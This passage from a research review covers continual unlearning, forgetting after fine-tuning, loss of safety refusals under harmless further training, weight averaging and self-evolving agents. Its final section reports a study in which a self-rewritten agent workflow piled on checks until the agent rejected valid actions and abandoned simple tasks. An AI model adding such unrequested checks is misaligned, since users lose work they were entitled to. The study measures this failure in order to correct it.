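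After 300 requests, the model trained with gradient ascent scored at about chance level on MMLU's four-choice questions. FIT kept the MMLU score almost unchanged, but its Retain Utility fell to 0.71, so much of the change in recently learned material did not show up in MMLU, which tests general knowledge. Choosing the algorithm by importance mattered most. Without that step, Forget Degree ended at 0.14 and Retain Utility at 0.07. On a larger model, Qwen3-14B, FIT also kept the MMLU score nearly unchanged, but the model scored 74% on GSM8K's maths problems, compared with 85% for the reference.

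Forget Degree can give the same score to a model that deleted too much and a model that deleted too little. If the reference scores 0.4 on the deleted texts, models that score 0.2 and 0.6 both get a Forget Degree of 0.5. The measure therefore can't show whether deleted material is coming back.

### Knowledge erosion and forgetting reversal

Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, a study from April 2026, measure the two failures separately in image classifiers. Let $A_t(D)$ be the model's accuracy on data $D$ after deletion phase $t$. With $R_t$ for the data still retained at that phase and $F_t$ for the data deleted in it, they define, for any later phase $t+k$,

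$$\text{knowledge erosion:}\quad A_{t+k}(R_{t+k}) < A_t(R_t),$$

$$\text{forgetting reversal:}\quad A_{t+k}(F_t) > A_t(F_t).$$

Here erosion means a fall in accuracy on retained data as deletions accumulate, whatever the mechanism. The researchers summarise it by averaging the drops between successive phases. The intermediate values cancel, leaving $(A_1(R_1) - A_T(R_T))/(T-1)$ for $T$ phases, so the average excludes any damage from the first deletion and any dip that later recovers.

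One experiment used a classifier that recognises 100 people from photographs. Each of three phases deleted the classifier's knowledge of three people. The table shows accuracy on test photographs, averaged over three runs with different people.

| Method | Retained people, after phases 1 / 2 / 3 | First three deleted people, after phase 1 | The same people, after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 96.7% / 96.8% / 96.7% | 0% | 0% |
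| Gradient ascent | 88.9% / 89.5% / 90.7% | 36.3% | 92.4% |
| SALUN | 94.1% / 93.1% / 92.8% | 0.7% | 37.8% |
| Boundary shrinking | 85.2% / 68.7% / 40.7% | 14.3% | 27.4% |
| SSD | 85.5% / 23.2% / 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 95.3% / 95.3% / 95.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| SAFER | 94.9% / 95.3% / 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

With gradient ascent, deleting three more people almost completely undid the first deletion, while accuracy on retained people rose slightly. SALUN, which trains selected weights on random labels, deleted the first three people almost perfectly at first, but the model later recognised them in more than a third of photographs. SSD, which changes weights that matter mainly for the deleted data, showed severe erosion and no reversal, but its 0% accuracy on deleted people means little because by the end the model recognised almost nobody.

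SAFER is Park and colleagues' own remedy. For retained images, it adds loss terms that keep the internal representations of each class close together and separate from other classes. For deleted images, it aims for a negative *unlearning margin*,

$$z_y - \max_{k\ne y} z_k ,$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the true class and the other term is the highest score of any other class. SAFER trains the model to give the deleted class a probability of zero and to spread the rest randomly over the retained classes. In the face experiment it prevented both failures. SCRUB, an existing method, came close, so three rounds of deletion need not cause serious erosion or reversal.

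SAFER did less well in another experiment, where the classes were age groups rather than individual people. Each phase deleted 20 people. A model can often predict the age group of someone it has never seen, so accuracy on deleted people should not fall to zero. After the third phase, SAFER's accuracy on people from the first two deletions was 79%, compared with 67% for a retrained model.

SALUN's accuracy on the first 20 people rose from 21% to 28% after the second phase. That counts as forgetting reversal under the definition, but the retrained model scored 62% on the same people. SALUN had deleted too much, so the rise brought its accuracy closer to that of the retrained model.

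### How one drift can cause both failures

In a made-up example, a classifier has deleted its knowledge of Anna and retained its knowledge of Ben and Carl. It gives a photograph of Anna a score of 2 for Anna and 3 for Ben, so it answers "Ben". It gives a photograph of Ben a score of 4 for Ben and 3 for Carl.

A later deletion lowers Ben's score by 1.5 on both photographs. Anna now has the top score on her own photograph, 2 to Ben's 1.5, which is forgetting reversal. Carl has the top score on Ben's photograph, 3 to Ben's 2.5, which is knowledge erosion. Anna can return because the first deletion had hidden the model's knowledge of her rather than erased it.

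Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, describe this drift mathematically. Let $L_i$ be the loss that training minimised for deletion $i$, so that a lower value means more thorough deletion. If $\theta_i$ are the weights just after that deletion and $\theta$ the current ones, the drift is

$$a_i = L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_i).$$

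A positive $a_i$ means deleted material is returning, while a negative value means the model is deleting it more than necessary, which can damage other abilities. Training on a new request does not include the data deleted earlier, so nothing directly controls the sign or size of the drift.

Their remedy applies the projection method from the linear models to the inputs that deleted material produces in each layer. As in the linear models, the number of free directions is limited. The method also projects updates from the retain term, which could otherwise bring deleted material back.

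Belieni and colleagues deleted knowledge of ten invented authors from Llama-3.2-3B in five requests. With gradient ascent and a retain term, the model's score for other abilities fell from 0.67 to 0.22, but it fell only to 0.57 when they added projection. The model trained with projection gave answers about the deleted authors that overlapped more with the original answers (0.38 versus 0.07 without projection), though the overlap without projection was low partly because that model was failing in general.

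ALKN's score in the same test fell to 0.04. In Wuerkaixi and colleagues' five-request test on Phi-1.5, it fell only from 0.52 to 0.45, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment, ALKN still worked moderately well after 300 requests. How well these methods handle repeated requests evidently depends heavily on the model and settings.

### What to measure after each request

After each request, a developer has to test retained material, the newest deletion and every earlier deletion to detect both failures. Each earlier deletion needs its own score. Xu et al. and Belieni et al. average over everything deleted so far, and that average would barely change if one deletion out of 300 completely reversed. General tests can reveal damage outside the retained sample, and a model never trained on the deleted material provides the target score.

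Ordinary questions may also miss hidden knowledge, so Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on other data and, separately, rounded the weights to four bits. Rounding can restore deleted material if the original and updated weights round to the same value. Small updates are therefore easier to reverse, but large ones do more damage. After rounding, FIT had the highest Forget Degree of the methods tested on Llama-3-8B.

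Checking whether a person's address has come back requires keeping the address, or at least a question and answer about it, even after that person has asked for its deletion.

FIT's results are hard to compare directly with those from the image classifiers. Xu and colleagues deleted 300 individual texts from language models with 6 to 14 billion weights, while Park and colleagues mostly deleted whole classes from much smaller networks in three phases. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so SAFER can push a deleted label below the others, but a language model can express a deleted fact in many ways. Gradient ascent failed through general collapse in the language models and mainly through reversal in the face classifier. The number and strength of the updates may explain this difference, but neither study tested that.

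A developer can avoid weight drift by blocking answers instead of deleting knowledge. *CURaTE* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and blocks answers to questions that resemble stored deletion requests. New deletion requests take effect immediately, and performance drops little as they accumulate. However, the information remains in the model, so this approach offers little protection if the developer publishes the weights.

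## Which skills and safeguards general assistants lose

Developers who update a general assistant can damage skills that they never meant to change and may not test. An early study by Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, measured this damage over a sequence of updates. They trained BLOOMZ, a family of language models, on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking a question that a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines under constraints. After each task, they tested the models on general skills that none of the five tasks taught.

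The scores fell step by step. In the 7.1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 33.1% to 25.6%. The reasoning score fell from 59.2% to 49.2%, and the reading comprehension score fell from 48.8% to 33.1%.

To summarise the losses, Luo and colleagues take the relative drop from the initial score $R_0$ after each of the $N$ tasks and average it:

$$FG = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{R_0 - R_m}{R_0}.$$

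On MMLU, $FG$ was 9.5% for the smallest model, with 1.1 billion weights, and 18.4% for the largest. Luo and colleagues concluded that forgetting gets worse as models grow, at least in this range. They qualified this in a later version of the paper, because most of the knowledge questions have four options and all the models ended close to random guessing. The smallest model started at 27.2%, so its score had almost no room to fall.

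The later version also tests whether mixing 10,000 general instruction examples into the training tasks reduces forgetting. With these examples, Llama-7B's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 30%, instead of to 26.8%. All these results come from a single task order, and from narrow tasks that the models trained on three times at a constant learning rate. They show the harm careless updating can do, but they are a poor guide to how much today's assistants forget.

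### Answers lost and answers gained

An average score can also hide forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues argue that forgetting one US president does not "average out" when a model learns another. They therefore compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. They define forgetting as the share of answers that change from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that change from wrong to right.

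Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-choice questions before and after an update, with these results:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, yet the model has lost ten answers and gained ten others.

Some of these changes may be luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is then one lucky guess on average, so a model with accuracy $a$ gets a share

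$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

of the questions right by luck. Here that is $0.3/3 = 10\%$, which means the model really knows 60% of the answers. To estimate how many right answers turn wrong by chance, they multiply the lucky share before training by the error rate after it:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}) = 0.10 \times 0.30 = 3\%.$$

Subtracting this from the observed 10% leaves 7% forgetting. The same correction leaves 7% backward transfer.

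This correction may be too small. The 30% error rate covers all the questions, including those the model knows, but lucky guesses happen only on questions it doesn't know. If the model guessed again on those questions, it would be wrong 75% of the time, so chance would account for 7.5 of the 10 lost answers and real forgetting would be only 2.5%. But a model often repeats its earlier guess, and then chance accounts for less. Real forgetting in this example could therefore be anywhere from 2.5% to 10%.

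Correcting for luck helps explain the result on model size. Subtracting the lucky share from accuracy leaves $(ka-1)/(k-1)$, the share of questions a model answers correctly without luck, which is also the most it can lose through forgetting. By this estimate, the largest BLOOMZ model's share on MMLU fell from 10.8% at the start of training to 0.8% at the end. The smallest model started at only 2.9%, so it could not have lost as much.

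### Losses at each stage of training

Harmon and colleagues applied their method to almost 30 pairs of models, one from before and one from after a stage of training. Most of the models are public and in use. The tests covered about 100 subjects, from culture to logic.

| Stage of training | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate, more for maths models | Few |
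| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, most in culture and knowledge | Moderate, most in maths |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, more in culture and knowledge | Many in maths and logic |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | Few | Few |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | Varied | Varied |

Larger models usually forgot less, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues found. In the last row, the breadth of the new data seemed to matter. The OpenThinker models, trained on a mixture of subjects, had low to moderate losses and moderate gains, while models trained only on code lost many answers and gained few.

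Fine-tuned models can get answers wrong without having lost the underlying knowledge. Some of the code models did not answer with a letter when the options were numbers, and others put their answers inside a program. Maths training similarly made models ignore the format of a quiz. Many of the gains may also come from better use of existing knowledge. An instruction-tuned model can answer a plain question that a base model needs careful prompting to answer.

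These results count against the idea that every stage of training does serious damage, though each comparison covers only one stage.

### Skills from post-training are the most fragile

Post-training turns a pretrained base model into an assistant. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal found that later updates do the most damage to the skills post-training adds. They fine-tuned four assistants, either on 5,000 invented news articles that contradict what the models know or on about 3,200 biomedical documents. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores after training on the news. The "limited-loss" versions were trained at the learning rate that taught the most news without lowering instruction-following, maths or code scores by more than about five points each.

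| Test | Base model | Assistant | Plain fine-tuning | Plain, limited loss | DiSC, limited loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Maths | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Code | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 | 81.7 | 76.2 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 | 53.6 | 54.1 |
| Science (GPQA) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 | 31.8 | 28.3 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 42.0 | 41.3 |
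| The news | – | 15.5 | 40.9 | 36.3 | 44.2 |

Post-training had raised the first three scores by more than 20 points each, and these three fell the furthest. Across the tests, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 to 0.98 in three of the models and at 0.56 in the fourth, Qwen3-8B. Post-training had lowered that model's mixed reasoning score from 56.5% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning on the news raised it to 53.9%.

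Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pulls an assistant back towards its base model. Most of the scores fit this conclusion, but the maths score in the table fell below the base model's. The type of test may also matter, because the scores that fell least come mostly from multiple-choice tests, which can miss changes in how a model writes.

Common remedies did not reliably help. When Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the articles in its own words before training, its instruction-following score was 63.9%, slightly worse than with plain fine-tuning. LoRA kept the score at 75.9%, but the model learned less of the news.

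The researchers' own remedy, DiSC, is a form of distillation. A frozen copy of the assistant serves as the teacher and reads a document from the beginning. The student sees one sentence $s_i$ without the sentences before it, and learns to match the teacher's predictions for each word:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\;\big\|\;p_\theta(s_i)\big).$$

Suppose an article says that a company has moved to Oslo and continues, "Its staff there now speak Norwegian." The teacher is given the first sentence, so it predicts "Norwegian". Without that sentence, the student can match the prediction only by learning something about the move. Where the earlier sentences make no difference, the two models' predictions already match, so training changes little. Plain fine-tuning instead pushes the model towards every word of the article, including its style.

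When losses were limited in the same way, DiSC taught the models more than plain fine-tuning did in all eight combinations of model and data. The table also shows that a well-chosen learning rate alone prevented most of the damage, but the models learned less. The link between KL divergence and forgetting was inconsistent even within one model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between KL divergence and the loss in instruction following was 0.51 for the news and −0.55 for the biomedical documents.

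### Safety training before or after other training

Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, recognise abuse and avoid stereotypes. Later training can weaken these behaviours, as it can any other skill, even when the new data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows this in two 7-billion-weight models after further training on maths, film reviews or code. It treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting and adapts continual-learning methods to prevent it.

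Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* that the order of training matters. They trained the base model Llama 2 7B on one safety task and one ordinary task, in both orders. The safety tasks were judging whether a statement about a group of people is toxic (ToxiGen), answering questions designed to reveal stereotypes (BBQ), and responding well when someone objects to an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). The three ordinary tasks were answering science or common-sense questions. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost on the first task after training on the second, averaged over the three ordinary tasks.

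| Safety task | Safety loss when safety came first | Ordinary-task loss when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 16.3 | 3.1 |
| BBQ | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues | 2.8 | −0.2 |

In all nine pairings, coming first lowered the score on the safety task more than on the ordinary task. Part of the difference may come from the models' starting scores, which were 91% to 98% on the safety tasks but only 61% to 77% on the ordinary ones. One ordinary task had yes-or-no questions, so a model that started at 61% could lose only 11 points before reaching the 50% expected from guessing.

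The losses also fell unevenly across groups of people. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting for a group $g$ as its own loss minus the overall loss:

$$B_g = F_g - F.$$

The largest value was 10.1 points. After training on yes-or-no questions, the model's accuracy at recognising toxic statements fell by 38 points overall and by about 48 points for statements about Muslims. Of the 13 groups, that group had the largest loss after each of the three ordinary tasks, which would be unlikely by chance. On BBQ, questions about age and disability were always among the four worst-hit of the nine categories. A developer who checks only the average would miss these differences.

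To explain why models forget some tasks more than others, the researchers measured the curvature of the first task's loss, which appears in the quadratic formula for forgetting. The largest curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting and was markedly higher for ToxiGen and BBQ than for the other tasks. This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only six tasks.

A third round of training on 5% of the original safety data, roughly 110 examples for the question tasks, restored nearly all of the lost safety behaviour with little harm to the ordinary task. A short safety refresher after each update is therefore attractive. But Ung and colleagues did not test longer chains of updates, so they did not show whether a refresher works equally well after many updates.

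### Four harmless updates in a row

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train each of three assistants on a longer sequence: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. After every stage they measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from a standard test. The table gives the average over the four stages.

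| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| A fifth of the data, medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| A fifth of the data, smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

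Before any of this training, the Qwen2.5 and Llama models complied with only 2.1% and 3.2% of such requests. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, helped one model a lot but did little for the others.

The best results came from choosing the training examples. Bach and colleagues calculate the length of the loss gradient for each example $i$,

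$$G_i = \big\|\nabla_\theta\, L(x_i, y_i;\theta)\big\|,$$

which shows how strongly that example pulls on the weights. Their standard method first drops examples with unusually high or low loss, then trains on the fifth of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The random selection in the table is a useful control. It shows that training on less data explains about a fifth of the benefit for Qwen2.5 and nearly half for the other two models. Shortening long gradients instead of leaving those examples out helped Qwen2.5 only a little: it still complied with 31.2% of the requests.

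Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients are mostly those with very short answers, where the assistant would normally write at length. Training on them forces an abrupt change of style, which seems to weaken safety behaviour too. Without these examples, average performance on the new tasks was slightly higher than with plain fine-tuning for Qwen2.5, clearly higher for Qwen3 and the same for Llama. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with selecting medium ones. The medium selection adds about 51% to the computation.

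The averages don't show whether safety declined gradually across the updates or dropped sharply in one of them. Compliance varied widely between stages, with standard deviations of up to 28 points. The researchers also put general instructions first to reduce excessive refusals, so the first update was not neutral.

A sudden loss is plausible. Bach and colleagues build on earlier work by Peng and colleagues, who found that a model stays safe throughout a region around its weights and then fails abruptly at the edge. An ordinary safety test would show little change while the weights drift towards that edge. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called VISAGE, which moves the weights in random directions and averages the share of harmful requests that the model still resists:

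$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[100\% - S(\alpha)\big],$$

where $S(\alpha)$ is the compliance rate after a shift of size $\alpha$, and shifts that make the model fail completely don't count. In a single round of training on medium-gradient examples, Qwen2.5's compliance rose only from 2.1% to 5.8%, while VISAGE fell from 78.5 to 65.5. The score could thus give an earlier warning, but it requires repeating the safety test for many altered versions of the model.

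### Averaging with earlier weights

Another way to protect old skills is to average a model's weights with those of an earlier version. This needs no old data. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, do it several times during training. At regular intervals, and again at the end, they replace the current weights with

$$\theta \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta,$$

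where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the model from before the current task and $\beta$ is normally one half. Training then continues from the average.

A simple calculation shows why averaging the weights can work. Suppose both losses are quadratic along the straight line between the two sets of weights, with the old task's loss rising from 0 to 1 and the new task's loss falling from 1 to 0. Halfway along, each loss is $\tfrac14$, so the average keeps three-quarters of the improvement on the new task and undoes three-quarters of the damage to the old one.

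Frequent averaging also resembles a familiar penalty. If the loss includes $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\|^2$, which discourages distance from the old weights, a gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta + \eta\lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\nabla L .$$

Averaging after every step gives the same result if $\beta = \eta\lambda$ and the step size is $\eta/(1-\eta\lambda)$. Averaging only occasionally uses fewer computing resources, because the computer does not need the old weights at every step.

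On two sequences of 20 image tasks, this method ended with about the same mean accuracy as replay with 5% to 10% old data. It worked best on these tasks with averaging shortly before the end of each one and again at the end. When Llama 2 7B was trained on maths and then law, averaging after every quarter of the training again matched replay. Averaging only once, at the end, gave a worse balance between maths and law, even when Kleiman and colleagues varied $\beta$.

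Harmon and colleagues had less success merging three models with their versions from before a stage of large-scale training. Even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and OpenThinker3-7B much worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still lost a moderate number of answers.

Two differences between the studies could explain this. Harmon and colleagues merged only once, after training had finished, so no later training could repair what the merge disrupted. They also suspect that their models had moved unusually far. Over a long distance, the losses may not be close to quadratic, and the midpoint can then be worse than either end. Averaging is therefore reasonable during modest updates, but not a dependable repair after a large one.

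Averaging slows drift over many updates but doesn't stop it. Kleiman and colleagues use the merged model from each task as the old version for the next, so the reference point also moves.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it plan, use tools and keep notes. Some agents now improve themselves without human help. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that such agents get worse at earlier tasks as they adapt to new ones. The paper calls this decline "capability erosion", whether it is slow or fast.

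They study four things that an agent may update, and only one of them is the model's weights:

| What the agent updates | How earlier ability suffers | Result without protection | Result with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (its steps and prompts) | Extra checks reject valid actions | 41.8% on simple tasks | 52.8% |
| Library of written skills | New entries push out old ones | 82.6% on algebra | 84.4% |
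| Model weights | Training changes weights that old tasks need | 29.4% on anatomy | 30.5% |
| Memory of past cases | New notes displace or outrank old ones | 2.3% average retention gap | 0.7% |

The weights result comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. It wrote reasoned answers to anatomy questions, trained on those that reached the right answer, and then did the same for biochemistry and dentistry. A protective penalty similar to EWC raised its final anatomy score by 1.1 points, and that of a model with 3 billion weights by 1.4 points. Both gains are small, and the smaller model scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

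The largest effect was in the workflow, where GPT-5.1 rewrote the agent's instructions after failures on difficult customer-service tasks. Each added check made sense for the case that prompted it, but together the checks made the agent so cautious that it stopped partway through simple tasks it could have finished. The protected version kept reminders of what had made the original workflow succeed, and it also scored higher on the difficult tasks (33.4% against 23.9%).

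Yu and colleagues explain all four declines with the quadratic formula for forgetting, applied to a single step on the new task. The formula makes sense for weights, but it is only an analogy for workflows and written skills, which have no gradient. Workflows and skills are also easier to correct than weights, as documents in a retrieval system are. A developer can read a changed workflow, delete the check that causes trouble and keep the rest, or restore a skill that the agent removed.
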